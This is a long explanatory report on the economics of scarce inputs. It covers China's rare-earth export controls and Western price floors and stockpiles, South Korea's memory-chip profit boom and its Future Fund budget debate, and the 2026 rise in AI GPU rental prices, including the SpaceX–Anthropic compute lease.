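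Molycorp, an American company that had bought Mountain Pass in 2008, went public at $14 a share in July 2010, and its shares passed $70 the following spring. It borrowed heavily to build a new refinery and to buy a magnet-materials company for about $1.3 billion. Then rare earth prices collapsed, the refinery ran late and over budget, and in June 2015 Molycorp filed for bankruptcy with about $1.7 billion of debt. A group that included a Chinese minority shareholder bought the mine two years later for $20.5 million. Some of Molycorp's early backers had sold shares at around $50 in 2011 and kept the money, like the owner in the opening section's example who sold before the new use failed.

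### How the leverage faded

The political scientist Eugene Gholz argued in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014) that ordinary markets had already eliminated most of China's leverage. Investors had begun work on mines outside China before the crisis because they expected demand to grow. Chinese exporters smuggled material out or turned it into simple alloys that the quota did not cover. Oil refiners reduced the rare earths in their catalysts, and magnet makers found ways to use less dysprosium. Gholz concluded that governments had little reason to panic.

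Japan's experience mostly supports this. Some of its glassmakers replaced cerium with zirconium (Seaman 2012), and the IEA credits government and industry with cutting Japan's total rare earth demand by 30% from its 2010 level. A Japanese state agency and the trading house Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian company that mines in Western Australia and refines in Malaysia.

The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's rare earth export quotas and taxes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in March 2012. China defended its quotas as conservation, but the WTO's judges ruled against it in 2014, partly because the quotas restrained foreign buyers much more than Chinese ones. China ended the quotas in January 2015 and the export taxes that May. By then cerium cost a few dollars a kilogram again, so the ruling did little for the companies that had paid the high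 prices.

Gholz was right about China's leverage in 2010, but the low prices that followed also removed the incentive to keep building alternatives to Chinese supply. Japan bought 82% of its rare earths directly from China in 2010. Its dependence fell, then climbed back to around 70%, according to *Lessons from Japan's efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths*.

### The licences of April 2025

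On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven elements: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule also covered magnets containing dysprosium or terbium, and exporters had to declare the final user. Combs (2025) told a US congressional commission that China first matched the American tariffs. Because China sells more to the United States than it buys, equal tariffs hurt China more, and the licences helped offset that disadvantage.

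Exports fell sharply in April and May. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift car in Japan. In May the two governments cut most of their new tariffs for 90 days. Rare earths were only part of the reason, because falling markets had already put pressure on Washington. In June the two governments made a more direct bargain, in which China promised to approve licences faster and the United States lifted new restrictions on selling China chip-design software, jet engine parts and ethane.

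In late September the United States extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by a company already on it. China responded on 9 October with much wider rules that added five elements and required a licence for foreign-made parts that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese technology. Three weeks later, when Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, both sides suspended their new rules for a year. The United States also cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points.

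*Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that China's rare-earth controls have repeatedly restrained the United States from using its own tariffs, blacklists and export controls. The suspended blacklist rule is the best evidence, since Washington usually treats such measures as national security matters and keeps them out of trade talks. China also made concessions, including a promise to buy American soybeans.

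### When the truce ran out

On 9 November 2026, China's commerce ministry extended the pause by two months, to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) gives the continuing trade talks as the only reason. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen ten days later but reached no new agreement on rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Their governments still disagree about American controls on AI chips.

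The pause applies only to the October 2025 rules. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Rare Earth Trade Report* (2026) notes that the April licences remain in force. From November 2025 to September 2026, China sent the United States an average of 19.3 tonnes a month of the restricted compounds and metals, 75% less than before the licences.

*Divide and Rule?* (Evenett, 2026) found that China exported more magnets in the six months after the truce than in the same period of any of the previous four years, but distributed them unevenly among customers. In January and February 2026, the European Union received 44% of its magnet exports, while shipments to the United States were 22% lower than a year earlier, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator. In January, China tightened its controls on exports to Japan, which CSIS interprets as an attempt to deter Japanese support for Taiwan. Shipments of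 compounds and metals to Japan then fell sharply.

*Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026) gives prices per kilogram for 17 November, drawn from a report by the asset manager Sprott:

| Oxide | Outside China | In China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yttrium, high purity | $1,650 (North America) | about $9 | 185 |
| Dysprosium | $4,875 (Europe) | about $220 | 22 |
| Terbium | $10,500 (Europe) | $944 | 11 |

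Few tonnes are sold at the foreign prices, so those prices probably overstate what buyers with long-term contracts pay. Still, the gap between foreign and Chinese prices has grown since earlier in the year, when the IEA found dysprosium and terbium to be about five times more expensive in Europe than in China.

### A producer's profit and a state's power

Export licences stop Chinese yttrium producers from selling freely to the buyers who would pay the higher price, so the 185-to-1 price gap benefits whoever holds a licence or already has stock abroad. *Off-Season Dragged Down Rare Earth Prices in May* (Shanghai Metals Market, 2026) reports that the price of dysprosium inside China fell from 1,375 yuan a kilogram to 1,230 during May 2026 because output rose while demand was weak. Chinese producers have still done well in general. *China rare-earth price dip ends seven-quarter rally* (Li,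 2026) reports that the largest suppliers' cut to their concentrate price that summer was the first in eight quarters.

Supply denial, or refusing to sell, lets a state make another government change its policy, and it can cost the seller very little. China sent the United States 333 tonnes of yttrium in the eight months before the controls and 17 tonnes in the eight months after. The drop left American aerospace manufacturers rationing a material that they need for jet engines. At the Chinese price of $9 a kilogram, China lost about $2.8 million in sales on the missing 316 tonnes.

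The rare earth market is small because each product needs so little, as with the gallium in chips. The IEA calculates that tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car, or $40 on a car that costs $40,000 to build. It estimates that full enforcement of the October 2025 rules would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure is the value of everything that depends on the restricted parts, so actual losses would be smaller once companies redesigned products and used their remaining parts for the most valuable ones. Even a 1% loss would be $65 billion a year, far more than the world spends on rare earths.

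A windfall tax would not reduce this kind of power, because even if it took everything Chinese producers earn from high prices, their government would be just as able to refuse export licences.

### Why China had more leverage in 2025

In 2010 a Japanese or American manufacturer that couldn't get rare-earth oxides could often buy finished magnets from China instead. The 2025 licences also covered magnets, and by then there were few other places to buy them. Demand had also doubled since 2015, mainly because of electric cars and wind turbines.

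The choice of elements mattered too. The old quota had raised the price of cerium most, but glassmakers could replace or recycle it. The 2025 list consisted of medium and heavy rare earths and two closely related elements, all of which are harder to replace. China and Myanmar together mine 83% of the world's heavy rare earths, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*.

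Export licences let officials choose who gets rare earths, whereas a quota limits the total and leaves that choice to traders. Officials can supply a German carmaker while refusing an American weapons maker. Because applicants must name the final user, officials also learn which factories depend on which materials. China had also merged most of its rare-earth companies into a few state-controlled groups, leaving fewer small firms to smuggle. A new WTO case would probably achieve less than the one in 2012, because China now justifies its controls as national security and the WTO has had no working appeals court since 2019.

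Chinese officials may care as much about helping industry as about gaining bargaining power. Sanderson (2026), in a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that China's rare-earth strategy focuses on supporting its manufacturers and encouraging them to export. That goal limits how long China can withhold supplies, since a long cut-off would push its magnet customers to find other suppliers.

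The supply response that Gholz described has started again. In May 2025 Lynas became the first company outside China to produce separated heavy rare earths commercially. New refineries in the United States and higher output in Malaysia reduced the leading supplier's share of refining from more than 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, according to IEA figures reported by Enlit. China has a reason to slow the growth of this new supply, as a mine owner would. Its October 2025 rules restricted refining equipment and know-how. In June 2026 it barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American firms, including the new owner of Mountain Pass, according to S&P Global's *China's tougher rare earths rules put pressure on supply* (2026).

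China could also slow its competitors by easing the controls. Foreign prices would fall, and new refineries might go bankrupt, as Molycorp did. S&P Global's *Rare earth trade détente could undermine Western investments* (2026) reports that people in the industry feared this after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May.

### A guaranteed price for MP Materials

The main American answer to this problem is a price floor. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, and became its largest shareholder. It also lent the company $150 million to expand its refining, including a unit for heavy rare earths, and guaranteed it at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. If the market price is lower, the government pays the difference:

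payment = ($110 − market price) × kilograms sold or stockpiled

The market price was around $60 a kilogram when the parties signed. At that price and the planned output of about 6,000 tonnes a year, the guarantee would cost the government $300 million a year. At $100, it would cost $60 million. Prices have risen since the deal, and MP received only $8.1 million from the guarantee in the third quarter of 2026. Once a new magnet plant is running, the government will get 30% of the gain above $110.

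Banks judge a refinery by what they expect it to earn after it opens, and today's high price is a poor guide to that. The price floor gives them a minimum price to use when deciding how much to lend, and J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs soon provided MP with $1 billion. If cheap Chinese material flooded the market now, it would cost the US Treasury money but would not bankrupt the mine. A price floor would not have prevented Molycorp's construction delays, however.

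The deal has two weaknesses. The guaranteed price is for light rare earths, while China's April 2025 licensing rules mostly restrict heavy ones, of which Mountain Pass ore contains little. The government also negotiated with a single company instead of asking for bids. MP's shares rose by about half on the day of the announcement, so the remedy itself gave existing shareholders a windfall. The IEA recommends competitive tenders for such guarantees, which would let a government find the lowest price floor that some company would accept.

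Other buyers have copied the idea. By late October 2026, Lynas had minimum prices for more than half of its output. Some of these came from a Japanese venture that includes the state agency that rescued Lynas after 2010.

### Stockpiles and allied refineries

A stockpile is much cheaper. The IEA puts the net cost of holding a year's worth of exposed magnet rare-earth imports, for all countries outside China, at about $200 million a year. A stockpile gives the buyer time, but if it lasts one year and a new refinery takes four, the supplier still has three years of leverage. Rationing can make the stockpile last much longer. If weapons makers use a twentieth of a country's rare earths, a year's supply for the whole country would last them twenty years. Governments should fill the stockpile while the truce holds, because most of the material has to come from China. Congress has added $2 billion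 for the National Defense Stockpile, and the US government is backing a separate reserve for industry called Project Vault.

Replacing China's refineries is a much larger job. The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China would require investing about $60 billion over ten years, nearly half of it in refining. A refinery outside the dominant country costs 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. CSIS counts over $7.3 billion in American government commitments so far, and *Washington's five-week rare earths funding surge* (McGuire, 2026) describes seven deals worth more than $4 billion in five weeks. Many of these commitments are letters of intent, which the government can still abandon.

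Allies are contributing too. Australia is lending $1.25 billion for a refinery, Malaysia has promised not to ban rare-earth exports to the United States, and Tokyo and Washington are discussing a shared price floor protected by tariffs. The United States also plans to finance a 49% stake in a refinery in Saudi Arabia. These projects would spread supply among more governments, although some of the new suppliers may also use export licences as leverage.

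Most of the new capacity will arrive too late for the current dispute. From 1 January 2027, American weapons makers may no longer use Chinese rare-earth magnets, and CSIS doubts they can meet that deadline. MP's large magnet plant is due to start in 2028. By 2035, existing mines and plants outside China, with their planned expansions, would meet about half of the demand outside China for mined rare earths, a quarter of the demand for refined rare earths and less than a fifth of the demand for magnets.

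## Memory chips in South Korea

Memory chips have earned South Korea far more than rare earths have earned China, but so far have given it much less leverage. Two Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, make most of the world's working memory for computers. Both lost billions of dollars on chips in 2023, but in the third quarter of 2026 they made a combined operating profit of about 191 trillion won, or roughly $144 billion.

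### What memory does in an AI server

DRAM is fast memory that holds the data a processor is working on and loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash is slower memory that keeps files when the power is off. AI servers need a lot of both.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and each takes up one byte, the chip must read 100 gigabytes per token. Ordinary memory in a good server delivers about 500 gigabytes a second, enough for five tokens a second. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip, reads its own memory at about 8,000 gigabytes a second, enough for 80. One reading can serve many users at once, so a server's total output is much higher, but the speed of its memory often limits how fast a model can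 answer.

The B200 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which thousands of vertical wires connect a stack of 8 to 16 thin DRAM chips. The stack sits right beside the processor. A stack of the newest generation, HBM4, has 2,048 data lines, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module.

HBM also needs about three times as many wafers (the silicon discs on which factories print chips) as the same amount of ordinary DRAM, according to Micron, the third big maker, which is American. If a factory moves 30 of its 100 wafers to HBM, it makes 30% less ordinary memory and gains only about a third of that amount in HBM. So demand for AI chips has also raised the price of the memory in laptops and phones.

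### Why three makers could not expand quickly

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM and nearly all of its HBM. The Chinese company CXMT is growing, but American export controls keep it from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. Even an experienced maker needs years to add a factory. SK hynix decided in April 2024 to build a DRAM plant called M15X, and in October 2026 it was still working towards full capacity there.

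The slump of 2023 made the shortage worse. SK hynix had announced in late 2022 that it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Samsung paused work on a large factory at Pyeongtaek in early 2024 and restarted it only in November 2025, with production planned for 2028.

The makers also had little reason to expand quickly. Suppose that 3% more memory worldwide would lower the price by 10%. A company with a third of the market would have to raise its output by 9% to add that much, and its revenue would fall by about 2%, before counting the cost of the factory. Each of the three companies can therefore decide to expand slowly without any secret agreement. In 2005, however, Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) agreed to plead guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices.

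### From losses to an 80% margin

Chipmakers sell most memory under contracts and renegotiate the prices every month or quarter. According to the market researcher TrendForce, the contract price of a common PC memory chip (8-gigabit DDR4) was $1.30 in September 2023, $1.35 in early 2025 and $9.30 by December 2025. Its price rose more than most because the makers were phasing the chip out, but newer types also became several times more expensive. Prices kept rising in 2026. According to 证券时报's *暴增782.5%，芯片巨头赚翻了* (2026), the research firm Counterpoint raised its forecast for the third-quarter increase in DRAM prices from 5–10% to 10–20%.

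Operating profits, in trillions of won, rose even faster:

| Period | SK hynix | Samsung Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (full year) | −7.7 | 6.6 (chip division −14.9) |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 37.6 | 57.2 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 83.3 | 107.4 |

Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reports that SK hynix's latest quarterly revenue was 104.6 trillion won, 328% more than a year earlier, and that its operating margin was 80%. So revenue grew by about 80 trillion won while costs grew by only about 8 trillion. Making four times as many chips would have required far more materials, machines and staff, so most of the increase in revenue must have come from higher prices.

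SK hynix earned part of its gain by launching its first HBM in 2013 and continuing to develop it while few customers wanted it. But Samsung fell behind in HBM and still made the larger profit in 2026, which suggests that owning memory factories mattered more than preparing for AI.

### The Samsung bonus dispute

Workers were among the first to claim a share of the profits. In September 2025 SK hynix agreed to put 10% of its operating profit into bonuses and to remove the cap on individual bonuses. Ten percent of the operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 alone is 8.3 trillion won, or roughly 240 million won for each of about 35,000 employees.

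Samsung's union also wanted uncapped bonuses, but with a larger share, 15% of operating profit, according to the Taipei Times. After long negotiations and a strike threat, the company agreed to a new bonus scheme. Jung (2026), in *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?*, reports an estimate that employees in the memory division would each get up to 600 million won in 2026, or about $400,000 at the time.

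The repricing strengthened the union's position. Samsung was earning more than 600 billion won a day in early 2026, so a stoppage would have cost it far more than in 2023, when its chip division was losing money. The bonuses also raise the government's share of the gain, because a large company pays 25% national corporate tax on its profit, while an employee pays at least 40% income tax on anything earned above 300 million won a year.

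The settlement did little for workers at the chipmakers' suppliers. The head of one of the country's two main union federations wanted collective bargaining over the profits to cover subcontracted workers too. The labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, proposed "social solidarity wages", modelled on Nordic practice, to narrow the pay gap between large and small firms. The Korea Enterprises Federation told its members that unions should have no say in how companies distribute profits. An economist told Jung that a third party can't set a firm's wages under current law.

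South Korean businesses have helped weaken a profit-sharing plan before. Jo (2026) reports in *Korea weighs how to use Samsung, SK hynix-driven tax windfall* that in 2011 a former prime minister, Chung Un-chan, proposed that large companies share profits above their annual targets with suppliers. After resistance from business and within the government, the plan became a voluntary scheme with state incentives.

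### The "national dividend"

Late on a Monday in May 2026, Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, suggested on social media that the country should return part of the AI boom's gains to the public. He argued that these gains "are not the achievement of any single company" and called the idea a "national dividend". His suggestions included help for young people starting businesses, a basic income for farming and fishing communities, and better pensions.

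The Taipei Times described this as a tax on AI profits. The next day, South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, came close to 8,000 points for the first time, but then fell. The government said Kim meant surplus revenue from existing taxes, not a new tax. Kim's wording, "a portion of excess profits", could mean either. The difference matters to shareholders because a new tax would reduce what the companies keep, while a dividend from surplus revenue would only change how the government spends money it already collects.

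The fall may show that investors can make a government retreat without any lobbying by the companies. It is weak evidence, though, because the index had been setting records for a month and some investors were probably ready to sell anyway. Kim's spending ideas also survived. *45조 미래대응기금, AI보다 현금지원에 1.6조 더 쏟았다* (임 and 이, 2026) found that the September draft of the government's new fund contained more than 7 trillion won of cash and direct support, including a rural basic income.

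### What existing taxes collect

Breeze in Busan's *Can Korea Turn a Semiconductor Tax Boom Into the Next Growth Cycle?* (2026) points out that South Korea has no special tax on chips. The government collects more corporate tax from high chip profits, more income tax from bonuses, and more transaction tax from busy share trading.

The government collected 373.9 trillion won in national taxes in 2025 and originally budgeted for 390.2 trillion in 2026. By September 2026, it expected to collect about 465 trillion that year (이, 2026, *올해 초과세수 '50조원+α'⋯미래대응기금 얼마나 될까?*). *Korea set to draw up 'super budget' of over $578 bil* (Jun, 2026) gives a forecast of more than 600 trillion for 2027 if the boom continues.

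In June the government expected to collect about 125 trillion won of corporate tax from Samsung and SK hynix in 2027, at least 100 trillion more than in 2025. That estimate may be too low, because a 25% tax on the two companies' profits for the third quarter of 2026 alone would come to about 48 trillion won, before deductions and tax credits.

The ordinary tax system takes a large share of the gain without anyone having to define an "excess" profit. That share is still far below the 78% of profits Norway takes from oil companies, and most of what remains belongs to shareholders. SK hynix alone plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, through dividends and by buying back and cancelling shares. Foreigners own about half of each company, so much of this money will leave the country.

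### The Future Fund

In August 2026 the government proposed to save part of the extra revenue in a Future Fund, also translated as the Future Response Fund. Jun (2026), in *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*, explains that the government would set a benchmark for the coming year by extending the past decade's average growth in tax revenue. It would put expected revenue above that benchmark into the fund and could withdraw money in years when revenue fell short.

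The benchmark depends heavily on which years it covers. Domestic tax revenue rose from 182.0 trillion won in 2015 to 352.3 trillion in 2022, an average of 9.9% a year. By 2024 it had dropped to 298.3 trillion, lowering average annual growth since 2015 to 5.6%. Breeze in Busan compared two reasonable ways of calculating the trend and got results about 37 trillion won apart for 2024 and 43 trillion apart for 2025. The method that gave the higher figure for 2024 gave the lower one for 2025. The benchmark will also rise as boom years enter the ten-year average, so the government may start to treat windfall revenue as normal.

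The main opposition, the People Power Party, wanted to repay debt instead. On 2 December the parties reached a deal, and the National Assembly approved the fund and passed the 2027 budget by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. The deal lets the government use the fund's spare money to redeem bonds. It also lowers the limit on changing spending without parliament's approval from 30% to 20%, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026).

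The Future Fund is expected to start in 2027 with 201.5 trillion won (The Korea Herald, *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr*, 2026). About 39 trillion won will go to projects for young people, new industries, the regions and education, and 129.2 trillion won will go into a reserve.

Economists disagree about whether this counts as saving. *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충* (박, 2026) quotes one who objects that the government is increasing its debt while building the reserve. The budget puts national debt at 1,509.5 trillion won in 2027, or 48.0% of GDP. Using the whole reserve to repay debt would lower that to about 44%. Supporters answer that the country needs money for a changing economy and that the final version gives parliament more control.

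Some of the sharpest criticism came from finance ministry officials, who called the fund a "future extinction fund" (quoted in 김, 2026, *미래소멸기금 아닙니까?*). They argued that the budget ministry had invented a category of revenue so that it could spend the money as it chose.

The fund does shift power within the state. Local governments normally receive 19.24% of domestic tax revenue automatically, but the August plan excluded money set aside for the fund from that calculation. The government proposed to set aside 158.5 trillion won for 2027, of which local governments would otherwise have received about 30 trillion. They may get much of this back through the fund's projects, but ministers in Seoul would decide how it is spent. Ministers could also move nearly 8 trillion won without a vote if they used the full 20% allowance on every project.

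Parliament won some checks, but a smaller party complained that committee work on the bill had practically stopped and that the leaders of the two big parties had settled it behind closed doors (조 2026, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*).

### Deciding who gets memory

SK hynix says that long-term agreements with 14 large cloud companies cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Other buyers have to compete for the rest. Higher prices and shortages can both hurt a phone maker. If memory makes up 15% of a phone's cost and its price triples, the phone costs 30% more to make, and without enough memory the company can't make the phone at all. Rare earths mostly threaten manufacturers through shortages, because they make up so little of each product's cost.

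These agreements give SK hynix influence over which companies can build AI data centres, but they also commit it to customers that are at least as powerful. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can design chips that need less memory, or pay Micron to expand. Earlier memory contracts often fixed quantities more firmly than prices, but buyers still took less when demand fell.

The South Korean government has less control over memory exports than China has over rare earth exports. Since December 2024, American rules have restricted sales of HBM to China, including HBM made in South Korea. Samsung and SK hynix also need American permission to bring advanced equipment into their Chinese factories. In November 2025, when memory was already scarce, South Korea still promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs.

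### Factories and working hours

The companies have won several favours at home, but the timing makes it hard to attribute them to the windfall. In February 2025 parliament raised the tax credit for large companies' chip factories from 15% to 20% of the investment. Chip prices were still low then, and supporters of the increase argued that the industry was in trouble.

A better example came in December 2025, when the government proposed to relax a rule on holding companies. The change would let SK hynix set up companies to own its factories, with outside investors holding up to half of each company. The argument was that a single company could not pay for all the factories the country needed. That argument is less convincing now that SK hynix is returning 100 trillion won to shareholders.

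The 2027 budget proposal also included 21.3 trillion won for chips, AI data centres and "physical AI" such as robots (Jun, 2026, *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*). Breeze in Busan argues that the largest chipmakers can raise their own capital and that public money does more good when spent on power lines and other resources that many firms share.

The chipmakers have had less success on labour law. They asked parliament to exempt their researchers from the 52-hour limit on the working week, but parliament left the exemption out of the special chip industry law it passed in January 2026. In August 2025 it had also given subcontracted workers wider rights to bargain with the large companies they serve, despite strong opposition from business groups.

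### Too large to offend

The companies' size may give them more influence than their lobbying does. By early 2026 the two companies made up more than a third of the KOSPI's value, and several million South Koreans owned Samsung shares directly. President Lee Jae Myung had campaigned on a promise to raise the index to 5,000. A policy that hurts the two companies therefore also reduces many voters' savings and lowers an index the government uses to measure its success.

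The government also depends more on the two companies for revenue. If the forecasts are right, they will provide about a fifth of national tax revenue in 2027, up from less than 7% in 2025. South Korea would still be far from a rentier state, because other companies and citizens would pay the other four fifths. But a finance minister will find it hard to refuse a request from either company, especially when it could build its next factory abroad.

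Samsung had this kind of influence long before AI. Its head, Lee Jae-yong, went to prison for bribery in a scandal that brought down President Park Geun-hye. In August 2022, as the chip business was heading into a slump, a later president pardoned him, citing the needs of the economy. The repricing has probably made the companies harder to punish, though there has been no comparable case since to test this.

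### Earlier busts

Every past memory boom has ended. SK hynix's operating profit fell from 20.8 trillion won in 2018 to 2.7 trillion in 2019, and in 2023 the company made its largest loss on record. Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. These failures helped reduce the industry to three large makers, so each bust also made the next shortage more profitable for the survivors.

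Public revenue falls too. National corporate tax receipts dropped from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024. *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려* (임, 2026) reports that parliament's budget office expects above-trend revenue in 2027 and 2028 but none in 2029 or 2030. Without that revenue, the Future Fund's reserve could pay for projects at the 2027 rate for about three years. Lawmakers have already begun to draw on it for 4.1 trillion won of extra spending, some of it on childcare and allowances that families will expect every year.

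SK hynix predicts that the shortage will continue through 2030. If that is right, the two companies' profits could last much longer than in past booms, giving them more time to turn those profits into influence. But the forecast also gives all three makers, and CXMT, a reason to build the factories that would end the shortage.

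## Rented AI chips

The memory shortage helped to reprice a second asset, AI chips rented by the hour. The unit of this market is the GPU-hour, one hour's use of one chip (GPU stands for graphics processing unit). Suppliers include Amazon, Google and other large cloud companies, as well as newer firms called neoclouds that do little except rent out AI chips. In 2026 rents rose so much that a chip launched four years earlier rented for more in the autumn than at the start of the year.

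### The price of a GPU-hour

Nvidia's H100 chip went on sale in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Through 2023, AI developers wanted far more H100s than Nvidia could make. BCG, a consulting firm, estimates that renting one cost around $8 an hour at the peak in early 2024 and $1.96 in late 2025. By then Nvidia had raised its output, and its newer Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300) did more work per dollar. Most people in the business expected H100 rents to keep falling.

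Instead, rental prices began to rise. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of renting an H100 for a year rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then, half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s (a version with more memory) had none available. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

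Coding agents, video generators and free downloadable models had increased demand for AI chips. Supply was also tighter than it looked. As memory prices jumped, server makers raised their prices by even more, and some operators delayed or dropped new clusters. AI companies also renewed their leases on old chips, which kept most of them off the market.

Rents kept rising in the summer. The neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand price by about 30% on 1 June, and Amazon raised one of its rates by about 20% from 1 July (潘, *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏*). An H100 rented for $3.28 on 7 September, up 22% in a month, according to the index of Ornn, a trading platform for computing power (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*).

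### Why the indices disagree

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two hourly H100 prices for mid-October. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The index gives more weight to large rentals, and large customers usually negotiate discounts. The median came from just 36 listings, and a provider can keep advertising a price when it has no chips free to rent.

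SemiAnalysis adds that providers leave on-demand prices unchanged for long periods and then change them abruptly. In a tightening market, the share of chips in use therefore rises well before the advertised price does. Most of the business is in privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer.

Indices that try to track real prices also differ. Internetua's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives three prices for a B200 in early December: $8.92 from Ornn, $8.24 from S&P's new Platts index and $6.62 from SemiAnalysis. Over three months, Ornn's price had risen 40% and SemiAnalysis' 20%. Rents clearly rose a lot in the autumn, but exactly how much is uncertain. Most of the data come from neoclouds, so the indices also miss much of what the largest cloud companies charge.

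### Signs of easing in November

On 24 November SemiAnalysis told its clients that prices were starting to cool (Parekh 2026, *AI*). SpaceX had cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. On Ornn's index, B300 rents had fallen 24% since mid-October and H200 rents 16% since early November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, also in The Information, cited brokers who said start-ups were quietly looking to sublet servers.

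Ornn's head of markets, however, told TechCrunch that on-demand rents had dipped only once, when a new American export rule took effect. In the week to 28 November, rent for the B200 rose 4.7% while rent for the B300 fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Rents had probably stopped rising for some chips, but they were still far above their level in early September.

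A larger test will come in 2027. The bank JPMorgan estimated in June that makers would ship 23.3 million AI chips that year, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025.

### Owners, tenants and Nvidia

Who gains when rents rise depends on the contract. By March 2026, a tenant who had leased 1,000 H100s for a year in October 2025, at $1.70 per chip-hour, was paying about $475,000 a month less than a new tenant would have paid for the same chips. The tenant gets this windfall and can turn it into cash by subletting the chips. SemiAnalysis has heard of tenants who divide up their clusters to do this.

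Many of the largest leases are to AI companies, for four or five years at a fixed price. SemiAnalysis says such a lease usually earns a neocloud a return of 13% to 19% a year. The neocloud can borrow against the lease, but it doesn't benefit if rents rise later. The owners who gained most in 2026 had short leases about to expire, many H100s, or new clusters about to open. Small customers who rented on demand lost the most.

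Nvidia can take part of the owners' gain by charging more for new chips. According to 潘, a seller of Nvidia servers told The Information that the company could charge "almost any price". A full rack of 72 Blackwell chip systems cost about $5 million in the summer, and one customer expected to pay about $7 million for a next-generation rack.

Ornn calculates that a B200 can earn back its purchase price in about nine months at recent rents, before electricity and other running costs. If neoclouds could get chips immediately at that price and expected rents to last, they would keep buying until rents fell or Nvidia charged more. The quick payback therefore reflects both the wait for new chips and doubts about future rents. Those doubts also explain why neocloud shares were cheap in spring 2026 even though rents were rising. Investors expected a glut, so the owners did not become much wealthier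 as their income rose.

Nvidia has taken on some of the risk of a fall. It has committed up to $118 billion to support customers that run data centres and promised to buy up to $32 billion of computing from certain neoclouds if they cannot earn enough from other customers.

### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

SpaceX leases many Nvidia chips to Anthropic, although the two companies compete: SpaceX develops the Grok models and Anthropic develops Claude. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), quoted in Willison (2026), lists a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments in the first two months. Either side may end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the value over the full three years.

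The companies later enlarged the deal. In September Reuters reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus valued it at up to $84.5 billion (龙, in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*). Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares the terms in the two companies' filings:

| | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion at full delivery |
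| First date to give notice | about August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest end | early November 2026 | early April and end of May 2027 |

The firm commitment was much smaller than the headline figures. Under the June terms, Anthropic could have left after about six months and paid at most $7.5 billion of the $45 billion. When the US securities regulator's staff asked whether SpaceX had considered filing the agreements, SpaceX cited the 90-day exit as its reason for not filing them.

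A short lease suits an owner who expects rents to rise or who may want the chips back. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX said in its filing that it can use its computing capacity for its own AI products while renting some of it to others. From early 2027, SpaceX, a competitor, can therefore take back some of the chips Anthropic uses with three months' notice.

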